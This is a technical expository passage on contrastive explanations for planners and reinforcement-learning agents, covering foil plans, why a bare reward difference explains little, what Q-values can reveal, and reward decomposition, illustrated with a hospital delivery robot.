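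The last step is to compare the original plan with the alternative. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (Cashmore, Collins and colleagues, 2019) defines this comparison as the actions kept, removed and added, and the difference in cost.

| Part of the comparison | Tom loads pallet 2, against the original plan |
|---|---|
| Kept | Nine actions: Tom's two set-ups and the drives to reach them, and Jerry's delivery of pallet 1, with its last two steps 11 minutes later |
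| Removed | Tom's drive to shelf 2, and Jerry's loading, moving and unloading of pallet 2 |
| Added | Tom's drive back to shelf 6, and Tom's loading, moving and unloading of pallet 2 |
| Cost gap | 23.502 − 20.003 = 3.499 minutes |

So letting Tom load the pallet would delay the plan by three and a half minutes. But suppose the user had asked why Tom sets up shelf 6 rather than loading the pallet. That question is about a particular moment, so the program keeps the plan up to then, has Tom load the pallet and replans from the resulting state. It must also carry over whatever is still under way, such as Jerry's drive to shelf 4. No plan can finish from this state, because both robots are carrying pallets, no shelf is ready, and neither robot can prepare one. The answer therefore depends on which form of the question the engineer picks, and the wrong form gives a correct answer to a question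 the user didn't ask.

### Forced actions that do nothing

A planner can satisfy a constraint by including the required action without using it for anything. When Cashmore and colleagues forced Tom to pick up pallet 2, the planner had Tom put it straight back down. When Krarup and colleagues asked why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, they got a plan in which Tom spends 23.004 minutes driving there, setting it up and driving back, to no purpose.

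Krarup and colleagues then tried a stricter compilation. It marks every fact that the forced action makes true, passes the mark on through any action that relies on a marked fact, and requires a marked goal at the end. The planner met this requirement too. Tom carries pallet 1 to shelf 4, unloads it there, picks it up again and takes it to shelf 6. The plan now lasts 29.003 minutes. Shelf 4 has to be set up only because of this pointless stop, and they acknowledge that deleting the set-up, the unloading and the reloading together would leave a valid plan.

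The planner may also include the action the user suggests without producing the plan the user had in mind. Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018), in *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, describe two packages bound for different places, with a truck and a driver for each. A user who wants to keep one truck in reserve asks why the first package doesn't go into truck 1, where the second already is. If the planner replans from the start with that loading action required, it swaps the packages and still sends out both trucks. If it keeps the original plan up to the loading action and replans only what follows, one truck delivers both packages, as the user intended.

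Keeping the early part of the plan can make the alternative take longer than necessary. In a variant where one driver starts far away, the kept part still includes that driver's long walk, which is now unnecessary, and the plan ends at time 186. Replanning the part before the forced action as well reduces the end time to 104. Borgo and colleagues acknowledge that replanning the earlier part can also lose the context of a suggestion, and they leave open how a program could determine which parts of the context matter.

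### Waiting times, better plans and unhappy users

People won't ask many questions if each answer takes an hour. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 random questions about twelve problems from planning competitions and usually gave the planner three minutes for each. On every problem, the median increase in the time to a first plan was under four seconds. The largest increase and the largest decrease both came from a crate-stacking problem that had originally taken 245 seconds. One constraint added 117 seconds, while another cut nearly all of the 245, presumably by closing off an unproductive part of the search.

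For 86 of the 840 questions, the planner found no plan within the limit, though it didn't prove that any of them were impossible. The medians exclude these questions because they have no planning time. Questions that removed an action failed most often, 30 times out of 120, perhaps because some of those actions were essential.

A second experiment tested asking several questions in a row, leaving out those that replace an action. After twelve successive constraints, 20 of 30 problems still had a plan. When planning failed, the cause was usually one difficult constraint rather than the number of constraints.

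For six of the seven kinds of question, the median foil plan was less than 8.5 time units longer than the original, and for the other kind it was 21.5 units longer. But on the harder problems, many foil plans were better than the originals. In the best case, replacing one action shortened a plan of 256 units by about 85. Every foil plan is also valid for the original problem, so the planner could have chosen it. When the foil plan is better, the planner did A rather than B because it hadn't found the plan with B. These questions were random, so a user who has spotted a real weakness might find bigger improvements.

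Krarup and colleagues also tested the system with 20 volunteers, who questioned the warehouse plan until they were satisfied or saw no point in continuing. Half saw the foil plan beside the original with the differences and costs highlighted, and the other half saw the two plans without highlighting. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. The reported significance level is so extreme that the test must have treated each person's several ratings as independent, which overstates the strength of evidence from 20 people. Both groups received foil plans, so the study measures the benefit of the highlighting, not of the foil plans.

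Even people given the highlighted version wanted more explanation. One asked for "the logic behind the reason" for an action, and another expected an argument for using one thing over anything else. In the example above, the user can see that Jerry's last two steps moved by 11 minutes, but has to work out alone that Jerry was waiting for Tom to leave shelf 6. Krarup and colleagues accept the criticism and suggest using the causal structure of the two plans to look for the features of the problem that cause the difference in cost.

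### What follows B in a Markov decision process

In an MDP, the engineer has to choose which policy the agent follows after B. The foil's Q-value is the expected reward if the agent takes B and then returns to its own policy, π, but the questioner may have a different policy, μ, in mind. To value the foil under μ, the engineer replaces V^π(s′), the reward expected from the next state onward, with V^μ(s′) in the Q-value formula.

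That change can reverse the answer. Suppose again that the hospital robot can wait a minute at the ward door. This time it learned its policy by trial and error, seldom went near the ward, and never discovered that waiting is worthwhile, so its policy at the door is to drive straight on. The nurse assumes that anyone would wait.

| What the robot does at the ward door | Ward | Corridor | Reward difference |
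|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on, as its own policy says | 20 − 4 − 6 = 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Waits a minute, as the nurse would | 20 − 5 = 15 | 12 | −3 |

The corridor is better by 2 if the robot follows its own policy, but the ward is better by 3 if it follows the nurse's. Both figures are correct. The first explains the robot's choice, because the robot compared 12 for the corridor with 10 for the ward. The second shows that the choice was poor, and that the fault lies in what the robot would have done at the door. If an engineer reports only the first figure, the nurse will believe that the ward is a bad route.

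Such a reversal can't happen if the agent's policy is optimal, because no other policy could then earn more after B. Switching to the questioner's policy therefore can't raise the foil's value. An optimal robot would have gone through the ward.

The agent's own policy is also easier to use, since the agent may already have Q-values for it. To evaluate the nurse's policy, somebody has to write it down, at least for the states that matter, and then compute its value from a model or try it out. Users seldom describe a policy in that much detail. In classical planning, the nearest equivalent to writing down the policy is a series of user questions, each adding a constraint, until the foil plan matches what the user had in mind.

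### Estimating the foil from sampled runs

Agents built on language models often have no table of probabilities to sum over. *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that complete simulated tasks by calling software tools and talking to a user. At each decision point, the agent can ask the user a question, search for information, make a reversible change, or make an irreversible one. Liu and colleagues copied the state of the simulation, forced one of these kinds of action for a single turn, and then let the agent finish the task itself. They did this for every permitted kind of action at 1,036 decision points, which gave 3,115 outcomes. Each run scores 1 for success or 0 for failure, minus penalties for interaction and for any irreversible step taken without permission.

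They wanted training data for a controller that steers the agent, not explanations. Still, the gap between two of these scores estimates a reward difference, with the agent following its own policy after the foil. The estimate is shaky because they ran each action only once. When they repeated the procedure to get three sets of runs, the best action changed at 345 of the 725 decision points they could compare, even though they had turned off the model's random sampling.

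One run isn't enough to compare the hospital robot's routes. Most trips through the ward go well, so a single run would usually rank the ward above the corridor. The ward's reward has a standard deviation of 12, so even the average of 144 trips has a standard error of 1, half the difference the engineer is trying to measure.

Liu and colleagues also found that a value for forcing an action once poorly predicts the effect of forcing actions repeatedly. When their controller overrode the agent at 93% of decision points, the agent's overall score fell by 0.07. When they added a rule that handed control back early, the controller stepped in at 23% of the points and the score rose by 0.03. They point out that each training example covers one forced turn followed by the agent's usual behaviour, whereas repeated overrides change what comes next. Errors in the controller's predictions may have contributed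 too, but adding up one-step comparisons is still not a sound way to judge a whole policy that the user has in mind.

### How the foil goes wrong

Some foils are impossible, so Borgo and colleagues let the user choose only actions whose preconditions hold at that moment. This rules out loading a pallet that isn't there, but not Tom loading pallet 2, which would leave both robots stuck. In *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues look for the nearest foil that works. In their example, a robot reaches for a handle, and the user sketches a more direct approach that would make the robot hit an object behind it. The program reports the problem, asks whether the user meant a similar movement that avoids the collision, and explains that this movement has a higher cost than the robot's own. Announcing the substitution is important because the user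 may have cared about the part that changed. An engineer should also distinguish "B can't work" from "the planner found no plan with B in three minutes", because planners are typically bad at proving that no plan exists, as Fox and colleagues note.

Other foils are too vague to compute. In their survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati call "why isn't action a in the plan?" a partial foil, since it stands for every plan that contains a. Choosing the optimal plan among these makes the strongest case for the foil, but the user may have meant another. "Why this plan?" is vaguer still because its foil is every other plan, and as in Winikoff's coffee agent example, covering every possible foil can bring back the full plain answer. Some complaints can't be expressed in the planner's vocabulary. In an example from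 Krarup and colleagues, a user thinks pallet 1 took too long to arrive. Their system has no constraint for the time between two actions, so the user has to ask several narrower questions instead.

A weak planner can also produce a poor foil plan, and this error is hard to notice because the answer looks complete. If the planner misses a better plan with B, the reported cost gap is too large, and A seems a wiser choice than it was. Brandão and colleagues gave a motion planner 10 seconds to find a way to a shelf, then asked why the robot didn't go round the left side of a table. The same planner found such a path when it ran for about 30 seconds. Their program therefore answers that the planner would have found B with more time, not that A was better. If the user can write out a whole plan, the engineer can skip the search and have a plan-checking program compute its cost, as Fox and colleagues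 suggest for comparing plans on a new measure.

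## Why the difference in expected reward is not enough

Once the nurse and the engineer agree on what "rather than the ward" means, the planner can evaluate that alternative. The engineer can then reply that the expected reward was 12 for the corridor and 10 for the ward, so the robot took the corridor. This is true, but it doesn't mention the trolleys.

### An answer that fits every question

In each state, an agent that maximises expected reward takes an action whose Q-value is at least as high as any other action's. So if the agent did A rather than B, A had the higher Q-value or the two were tied. A nurse who knows how the robot chooses can work this out from the question "why A rather than B?" alone. The same answer would apply to a can-collecting robot that recharges rather than searches, or a car that brakes rather than swerves.

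Fox and colleagues warn against explanations that state the obvious. They argue that someone who asks for an explanation believes the system has knowledge that they lack. "Because it got me closer to the goal" doesn't provide that knowledge, since everyone already assumed as much. "Because it had the higher expected reward" is the same answer for an agent that works with rewards.

Adding the Q-value doesn't help most people. *Explainable robotic systems* (2020) gives the example of a robot that explains turning left by reporting that "left" has a Q-value of −0.181. This may be the highest value available, but the paper calls such a reply "pointless for a non-expert user". According to *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020), giving the values of both actions is little better, because they provide hardly any insight into the agent's reasoning.

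A user trial lends this complaint some support. *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Young and colleagues, 2022) compared technical explanations based on Q-values with explanations based on an action's probability of success. Non-expert participants rated the probability-based explanations higher, and with less variation.

A probability of success is easier to understand than a Q-value, but it can also leave out the reason for a choice. The hospital robot makes its delivery on either route, even after a collision, so its probability of success is 1 in both the corridor and the ward. The nurse can't learn from this why the robot chose one route over the other.

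### Three hospitals with the same two numbers

Suppose the nurse accepts the numbers and tries to work out what produced them. The numbers would be the same in at least three different hospitals. In each, both drives take as long as before and nothing goes wrong in the corridor.

In the original hospital, trolleys sometimes stand at the ward door. The second hospital has no trolleys, but its ward door has a 0.3 chance of being locked. If the door is locked, the robot stops after its four minutes without delivering anything, so it does not receive the 20 for the delivery. In the third hospital, the ward door is clear, but trolleys stand by a lift that the robot passes on the way to the ward. The chance of a collision and the penalty for it are the same as in the original hospital.

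| What can go wrong on the way through the ward | Q-value of the ward | Reward difference | What would make the robot choose the ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trolley at the ward door | 20 − 4 − 0.2 × 30 = 10 | 2 | Clearing the ward door |
| A locked ward door | 0.7 × 20 − 4 = 10 | 2 | Keeping the door unlocked |
| A trolley by the lift | 20 − 4 − 0.2 × 30 = 10 | 2 | Clearing the space by the lift |

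Each remedy works in only one of the three hospitals. There it raises the ward's Q-value to 16, and a robot with an up-to-date model changes its route. A nurse who has heard only "12 against 10" can't tell which remedy to try. The hazards also differ in ways a hospital would care about. With the locked door, nobody gets hit, but three trips in ten leave a patient without medicine.

More detail about the amounts of reward would help only partly. With trolleys at the ward door, a trip earns either 16 or −14. With the locked door, seven trips in ten earn 16 and the other three earn −4, so a reader could tell these hospitals apart from a list of possible totals. But trolleys by the lift produce the same totals, with the same probabilities, as trolleys at the ward door. Those two hospitals differ only in where the trolleys stand, so no information about amounts of reward can distinguish them.

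### A number without a fixed scale

Multiplying every reward by ten raises the margin from 2 to 20 but doesn't change the robot's route. A nurse might well think the decision was clear-cut if told the margin was 20, and a toss-up if told it was 2.

Expressing the difference as a percentage doesn't solve this. Liu and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to the value of every action changes neither the best action nor any difference between actions. It does change the percentages. In the original hospital, the robot always makes its delivery, so raising the delivery reward from 20 to 100 adds 80 to both routes, making the Q-values 92 and 90. The corridor's advantage falls from 20% to about 2%, although nothing that bears on the choice has changed.

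It would be better for the engineer to express the corridor's advantage in expected reward as equivalent to two minutes of driving, since that figure stays the same when the rewards are rescaled. But the nurse knows that the corridor takes four minutes longer, and will probably think "better by two minutes" is a mistake. To clear that up, the engineer has to mention the trolleys. The missing cause is a more serious problem than the units, because the engineer can fix the units without learning anything more about the hospital.

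In the hospital with the locked door, raising the delivery reward to 100 again gives the corridor a Q-value of 92, but the ward's is only 0.7 × 100 − 4 = 66, so the difference grows from 2 to 26. The second reward function therefore distinguishes two hospitals that looked alike under the first. Several researchers have studied mathematically how much anyone can learn this way.

### What can be recovered from Q-values

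In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) ask which future states an agent expects when it prefers one action to another. They call the Q-value a "bottleneck" because it records how good an action is but not why. They prove that, in any MDP with more than one optimal policy, nobody can reliably work out which future states an agent expected from its Q-values if it was trained in the usual way.

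The proof uses a small example. An agent starts in state s0, where one action leads to s1 and the other to s2. This first step earns nothing. In both s1 and s2, one action earns 2 and the other earns 1, and then the task ends. An agent that chooses well earns 2 by either route, so both actions in s0 have a Q-value of 2. Someone who sees only this value can't tell whether the agent expects to pass through s1 or s2. Yau and colleagues conclude that Q-values can't show how the expected future states differ between one action and another.

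The example is deterministic and undiscounted, and the agent stores a separate Q-value for each action in each state and breaks ties arbitrarily. One example can't establish a claim about every task with several optimal policies. The proof also depends on how little the observer knows. Someone who knows that the first action leads to s1 can look up the Q-values there, which are 2 and 1, and predict the rest of the path. The proof does show that a value alone doesn't reveal the path behind it. The hospital example shows the same thing without a tie, since the robot at the pharmacy has Q-values of 12 and 10 whether it expects trolleys at the ward door or by the lift.

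*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact account of what an observer can recover from an agent's full table of Q-values, its rewards and its policy. In a deterministic task with a finite number of states, this information for a single reward function is nearly always enough to recover where each action leads. Each Q-value equals the reward for entering the next state plus that state's discounted value. If this sum is different for every state, the observer can identify the next state as the only one whose sum matches the Q-value.

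The method fails when two states have the same sum, as s1 and s2 do in the example from Yau and colleagues. This often happens when rewards are simple. In a maze where only the exit earns a reward, all squares at the same distance from the exit have the same value. The Q-values therefore show that an action brings the agent closer to the exit, but they may not show which square it leads to.

Transition probabilities are much harder to recover when transitions are random. Letcher and colleagues construct tasks, for any number of states from four up, in which the Q-values for one reward function don't determine the transition probabilities, even if the observer has those Q-values for every policy and every discount factor. They shift probability between outcomes while keeping the expected reward the same.

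The same can happen at the ward door. Suppose the robot might hit a trolley there, with a penalty of 30, or a patient, with a penalty of 60. The expected penalty is 6 if the robot has a 0.2 chance of hitting a trolley and no chance of hitting a patient, and it is also 6 if the robot has a 0.1 chance of hitting a patient and no chance of hitting a trolley. The ward's Q-value is 10 in both cases, whatever policy the robot follows afterwards, but few hospitals would regard the two cases as equivalent.

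Using more reward functions can solve the problem. Letcher and colleagues prove that, for almost any choice of rewards, the Q-values determine the transition probabilities if there are at least as many reward functions as states. They tested this on agents in a simulated building with four rooms. One goal was enough when each move always had the same result, four when wind disturbed the agent, and 20 when a move could teleport it. In another test, they recovered an accurate model of a simulated jointed arm from an agent trained on only four goals, even though the agent's Q-values were rough.

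For agents that have learned to pursue many goals, these results contradict the claim by Yau and colleagues that no method applied after training could produce such explanations. But the hospital robot has only one reward function, and its task involves chance, so its Q-values may well be ambiguous. For agents like this, it makes sense to record the expected future states during training, as Yau and colleagues propose.

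### Every comparison between actions, and still no forecast

If one difference in expected reward is uninformative, supplying many more may not help. In *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, Batra (2026) considers an observer who knows which actions are optimal in every state, for every reward function that depends on the state and the action. This knowledge determines the difference in expected reward between any two actions, provided that the agent then follows the same policy after either, but it doesn't determine the transition probabilities.

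A small invented example shows how this is possible. A robot works in two wards, east and west. Every hour it follows routine a or routine b, and its choice affects which ward it will be in an hour later. The discount factor is 0.5. Here are two models of the robot's world:

| Ward and routine now | Chance of being in the east ward next hour, model 1 | The same chance, model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| East, routine a | 0.6 | 0.5 |
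| East, routine b | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| West, routine a | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| West, routine b | 0.4 | 0.75 |

In model 1, the robot tends to stay in its current ward, while in model 2 its next ward doesn't depend on its current one. Yet whatever rewards a designer assigns to each routine in each ward, the difference in expected reward between the routines is the same in both models. For example, if each hour in the east ward earns 1 and the robot otherwise always follows routine a, a single hour of routine b is worth 0.125 more than an hour of routine a in both models.

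Switching from a to b raises the chance of being in the east ward by 0.2 in model 1 and by 0.25 in model 2. But the robot in model 1 tends to stay in its current ward, which makes the gap in value between the two wards 1.25 times as large as in model 2. Multiplying the change in probability by the gap in value gives the same difference in expected reward in both models. So an observer who knew every reward difference still couldn't tell whether a robot that follows routine a in the west ward has a 20% or a 50% chance of being in the east ward an hour later.

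Batra also calculates how much of the transition model the comparisons leave undetermined when all the transition probabilities are above zero. With n states and m actions in each, the model has mn(n − 1) free parameters. The models near the true one that agree with it on every comparison form a family with n(n − 1) dimensions. In the two-ward example, n and m are both 2, so four probabilities can vary, and two dimensions of variation remain after every comparison is fixed. The undetermined share shrinks as the number of actions grows.

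The theorem assumes a finite number of states and a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, so it doesn't strictly cover the hospital delivery, which has no discounting. Both models must also use the same states, actions and discount factor. The form of the rewards also matters. Batra proves that if rewards can depend on the state the agent lands in, knowing the optimal actions for all such rewards does determine the transition probabilities wherever the agent has at least two actions.

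The penalty for a collision is a reward of that kind, so an engineer could tell the hospitals apart by removing the penalty for collisions at the ward door, keeping the one for collisions by the lift, and running the planner again. The robot will now go through the ward if the trolleys are at the ward door, but will still take the corridor if they are by the lift. The engineer has to change the problem and watch the choice to learn this, because the original difference of 2 doesn't show it.

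An agent can choose well without keeping a full forecast. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) points out that the agent needs only the differences between the consequences of its actions, since anything that all the actions share can't change their ranking. The paper proposes a model that keeps the differences between the predicted futures and discards what they have in common. With a reward function, anyone can compute the difference in reward from the difference between futures, but they can't reliably work backwards. Explaining why the agent did A rather than B requires the difference between futures, such as a trolley on one route and none on the other.

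### A ten-minute gap between two trucks

The same problem arises in classical planning, where actions have deterministic outcomes. In *Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2024) assume that when a user forces B into a plan and asks why the new plan is worse, it doesn't help to answer "because of the constraint you added". The user already knows about the constraint.

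The main example has one driver and two trucks, only one of which is refrigerated. The driver must take meat to one customer and cereals to another. The drive from the depot takes 20 minutes to the meat customer and 10 to the cereal customer, and the customers are 15 minutes apart. The best plan uses the refrigerated truck and delivers the cereals first, which takes 10 + 15 = 25 minutes. A user asks for the ordinary truck instead, and the new plan delivers the meat first, which takes 20 + 15 = 35 minutes.

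The ordinary truck takes ten minutes longer because meat spoils in it after 22 minutes. On the shorter route the meat would arrive after 25, so the driver has to deliver it first. But suppose the meat kept all day, and the road from the depot to the cereal customer crossed a bridge too weak for the ordinary truck. That truck would still have to take the 35-minute route, and the gap would still be ten minutes. The user could solve the first problem by packing ice, because the meat needs to last only three minutes longer, but ice wouldn't help with the bridge.

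Krarup and colleagues give a weight limit on a bridge and a truck's refrigeration as examples of the reasons a good answer should contain. They cite Lipton's condition as their inspiration and look for the causal differences between the two plans by simplifying the problem until the gap between them disappears.

### What a reward difference is good for

The reward difference still has some merit as an answer, because when an agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, the Q-values cause the choice. If somebody changed the stored value for the ward from 10 to 13, the robot would go through the ward even though the trolleys were still there. If a porter removed the trolleys and nobody updated the robot, it would keep taking the corridor. In this sense, the Q-values are a more direct cause of the detour than the trolleys are.

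The answer also rules out other explanations. A learning agent sometimes takes a random action to explore, and a planner may never have considered B or may have missed a good plan that includes it. Someone who suspects one of these causes learns something from being told that the robot evaluated the ward and arrived at 10. The objection that the answer fits every question therefore applies only when the questioner already assumes that the agent worked as its designer intended.

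Some researchers in explainable planning accept answers of this kind. Fox and colleagues think it is usually enough to show that the agent's plan is no worse than one that follows the user's suggestion. If the user was judging by a different measure, such as safety instead of time, the explainer can point that out. But Fox and colleagues reject an answer that only compares heuristic values, the planner's internal estimates of the distance to the goal, unless those values are translated into terms more informative to the user.

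*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* defines an explanation as something that lets the person verify that the planner wouldn't produce the foil, or that the foil is no better than the agent's plan. By this definition, the 12 and the 10 can be enough for an engineer who has the robot's model and can recompute them, but too little for the nurse, who has to take them on trust.

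The size of the difference is also useful because it shows how close the decision was. Liu and colleagues show that if the gap between the best and second-best actions is larger than the possible error in the estimated differences, the agent has picked the best action. With a gap of 2, an error of at most 1 can't have made the robot choose the wrong action, but an error of 3 could have. The gap is also the average reward lost each time someone overrules the robot. If a nurse sends it through the ward once, the loss is 2 on average, which might be worth it in an emergency.

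But the gap doesn't show how much would have to change in the hospital before the robot chose the ward. In the hospital with trolleys at the ward door, the chance of a collision would have to fall from 0.2 to below about 0.13. In the one where the door is sometimes locked, the chance of finding it locked would have to fall from 0.3 to below 0.2. In either hospital, the robot would also switch if the corridor took more than 10 minutes.

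An engineer who knows the model may need only the two numbers. Without mishaps, the route through the ward would earn 20 − 4 = 16, so a Q-value of 10 means that mishaps reduce the reward by 6 on average. If trolleys are the only hazard in the model on that route, the engineer has found the reason. This works because the engineer already knew about the trolleys and used the number to confirm that they account for the loss.

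Lipton's Difference Condition requires a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil's not happening. "The corridor had the highest Q-value" seems to meet it, since this caused the drive and the ward had no such advantage. But the same explanation would meet it for every untied choice that a maximising agent makes, in any of the three hospitals. The condition is supposed to separate the causes that made a difference from those that didn't, but it can't do so here because the Q-value already combines them all.

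The answer fails even under Rachum and colleagues' wording, which compares the fact's history with the foil's own. If the robot had gone through the ward, it would have done so because the ward had the highest Q-value. Both histories therefore include some highest Q-value, just as both of Lewis's possible trips involved some invitation. "Trolleys stand at the ward door" is a better answer under either wording. It explains the detour in the original hospital but would be wrong in the other two.

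The robot chose the corridor by a margin of 2 in expected reward, but it would have made the same choice with a margin of 0.01. The size of the gap therefore isn't a cause of the choice and doesn't help explain it, though it can help the nurse decide whether to overrule the robot.

However, the arithmetic behind the gap shows that the trolleys outweighed the shorter drive, which the Difference Condition can't show. The trolleys lower the ward route's reward by 6 on average, while the shorter drive raises it by 4. The nurse needs to know both numbers and what each stands for, but the reward difference gives only the net 2.

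## Splitting the difference by kind of reward

Reward decomposition keeps the 6 for collisions separate from the 4 for driving time. The designer divides the reward into named parts, called reward components, and the agent or the engineer computes a separate Q-value for each.

Many tasks already have such parts. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the computer game Dota 2, where an agent's single reward added up more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth. Earlier researchers had divided rewards to make agents learn faster, but Juozapaitis and colleagues did so to explain why an agent prefers one action to another.

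### A Q-value for each component

The method begins by writing the reward as a sum, where c stands for each component in turn:

R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a)

For the hospital robot, the components are delivery, time and collisions. Next, each component gets its own Q-value, Q_c(s, a). It works like an ordinary Q-value but counts only rewards of that kind. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the component Q-values add up to the ordinary one:

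Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

The last step is to subtract the foil's value from the fact's, one component at a time:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, A) − Q_c(s, B)

A positive Δ_c is a reason for A and a negative one is a reason for B. The Δ_c values add up to the reward difference.

| Reward component | Corridor (A) | Ward (B) | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Time | −8 | −4 | −4 |
| Collisions | 0 | −6 | +6 |
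| Total | 12 | 10 | +2 |

The engineer can now tell the nurse that the corridor is slower, but that the robot expects to lose more from collisions in the ward than it would save in time. The same subtraction for all three hospitals gives:

| What can go wrong on the way through the ward | Delivery | Time | Collisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trolley at the ward door | 0 | −4 | +6 | +2 |
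| A locked ward door | +6 | −4 | 0 | +2 |
| A trolley by the lift | 0 | −4 | +6 | +2 |

A nurse who sees a difference of +6 under delivery knows the problem is missed medicine rather than knocked trolleys. But the reward components are the same whether the trolleys are at the ward door or by the lift.

A designer can also separate the amount of each component from its importance. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) gives each component a weight w_c, so that Q(s, a) = Σ w_c Q_c(s, a). The hospital's components can then be counts of deliveries, minutes and collisions, with weights of 20, −1 and −30. The corridor takes four more minutes than the ward and avoids 0.2 collisions on average. Dividing 4 by 0.2 shows that the robot prefers the corridor as long as a collision counts for more than 20 minutes of driving. The designer set it at 30,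 so a nurse who thinks a collision should count for only ten minutes can dispute that weight.

Because the weights are separate from the component Q-values, an engineer can vary them without retraining the agent. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) values footballers' actions with weighted components for shots, the end of possession and keeping the ball near the opponent's goal. It sets the weights by rule of thumb and treats later changes to them only as a test of how sensitive the existing estimates are. An agent trained under other weights might also play differently after the action being valued, which would change the component Q-values themselves. The hospital robot has no further choices after the pharmacy, so the figure of 20 minutes is exact in its case.

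### Components that don't match what the agent does

An engineer with a model can compute each component exactly, assuming the agent follows its own policy after the first action. An agent that learns by trial and error has to estimate the components, and some learning methods estimate the wrong quantity.

One method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), trains each component separately, as if the agent will then do whatever is best for that component alone. Suppose the robot can wait a minute at the ward door to let the trolleys pass. HRA values time as if the robot drives straight on (−4) and collisions as if it waits (0). Adding 20 for the delivery makes the ward appear to be worth 16, but no policy earns more than 15 there. Someone reading these components would wrongly believe that the robot could be both quick and safe.

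Juozapaitis and colleagues found a more damaging case in a small grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure. An agent trained with HRA stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall until time ran out. Taking the treasure would end the episode, whereas after any other move the agent could still fetch the gold or the treasure. The agent's component Q-values showed that HRA counted both in full, so walking into the wall always appeared worth more than finishing.

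A method called SARSA introduces a different error because it learns the value of the policy the agent follows during training, including random exploratory moves that stop after training. The game agent in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* learned this way. After training, it attacked its own side only when it had no other choice, but the component for damage to friendly forts remained strongly negative even for many attacks on enemies. Eight of the study's 124 participants noticed that the agent gave too much weight to harming its friends, and all eight had seen the component Q-values.

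Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid both errors by updating all the components on the assumption that the agent will next take the action with the highest total. If the agent moves from s to s′ and receives r_c, the estimate of Q_c(s, a) moves toward

r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺)

where a⁺ is the action in s′ with the highest sum across all components. They prove that the estimates converge to the correct values for an optimal policy, provided that the agent stores them in a table and keeps trying every action in every state. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, although in the grid world a simple network's estimates came very close to the true values.

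Component values can also expose faults that don't show in the total. In a simulated moon landing, Juozapaitis and colleagues saw large positive values for components that could only be penalties. They traced these values to the optimiser, the routine that adjusts the network during training. It had produced small positive errors, which later updates amplified.

### The fewest reasons that settle the choice

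With ten or more components, a full list of differences may be too long to take in. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to a two-part "minimal sufficient explanation", adapting a stricter idea that Khan, Poupart and Black published in 2009.

The advantages to report are A's largest ones, taken in descending order until their sum is greater than d, the total size of A's disadvantages. In the original hospital, the only disadvantage is time, so d = 4. Collisions contribute 6, which is more than 4, so the set of advantages to report is {collisions}.

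To choose which disadvantages to report, the method removes the smallest of the chosen advantages and calls the sum of the others v. It then takes A's disadvantages, largest first, until their total is greater than v. The argument needs every chosen advantage because, without the smallest, the others would not outweigh these disadvantages. In the hospital, removing collisions leaves v = 0, and the time lost exceeds it, so the set of disadvantages is {time}. The explanation is that fewer collisions outweigh the longer drive. With the locked door, the same steps give {delivery} and {time}.

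The hospital has too few components for the method to save much. Suppose the designer adds four more, and the corridor compares with the ward like this:

| Reward component | Corridor minus ward |
|---|---|
| Collisions | +6 |
| Disturbing patients | +3 |
| Battery use | +0.5 |
| Delivery | 0 |
| Wheel wear | −0.5 |
| Missed pick-ups | −3 |
| Time | −4 |

The disadvantages add up to 7.5. Fewer collisions are worth 6, which isn't enough to outweigh them, but adding less disturbance brings the total to 9. Without disturbance the total would be only 6, and it takes extra time and missed pick-ups together, which add up to 7, to exceed that. The engineer therefore reports four of the seven components, saying that the corridor means fewer collisions and less disturbance, and that these outweigh the extra time and missed pick-ups.

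Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the reward difference by ten, but it leaves this answer unchanged. When A is better on every component, Juozapaitis and colleagues say that both sets are empty, but their formula, read strictly, still selects A's largest advantage.

In the moon landing, the short list showed that the agent fired its main engine near the landing pad because of its speed and distance from the pad, two reward components that exist only to guide it during training. The list's designers hadn't expected this, since avoiding a crash should have mattered most there. Such guiding rewards dominated most of the agent's decisions, and the real goals of landing safely and saving fuel hardly mattered.

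### Trade-offs in minutes and collisions

Reward decomposition compares two actions that someone has already chosen. Sukkerd and colleagues compare whole policies, and their program finds the alternatives itself. Their robot minimises a weighted sum of costs, such as travel time, collisions and intrusiveness, which is how much it disturbs people in the building.

For each objective, the program looks for policies that improve on the agent's policy on that objective by at least a set amount. Among these, it picks the one that scores best on the other objectives combined, while keeping a small weight on the improved one. The result is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other policy could improve one objective without making another worse. Sukkerd and colleagues call such alternatives rational because a person with different priorities might reasonably want them. If no policy improves an objective,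 the program reports that its value is already the best possible.

Suppose the program looks for a route for the hospital robot that is at least a minute faster, and finds the one through the ward. No route has fewer collisions than the corridor, so the ward is the only alternative. The completed template reads: "I could arrive 4 minutes sooner by going through the ward instead. However, this would add 0.2 expected collisions. I decided not to do that because the shorter drive is not worth the extra collisions."

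This message uses minutes and collisions, so the nurse doesn't need to know what a unit of reward is worth. Intrusiveness has no natural unit, and Sukkerd and colleagues think an expected total of invented penalty points would mean nothing to a user. Their program instead counts the places where the robot is not intrusive, somewhat intrusive or very intrusive.

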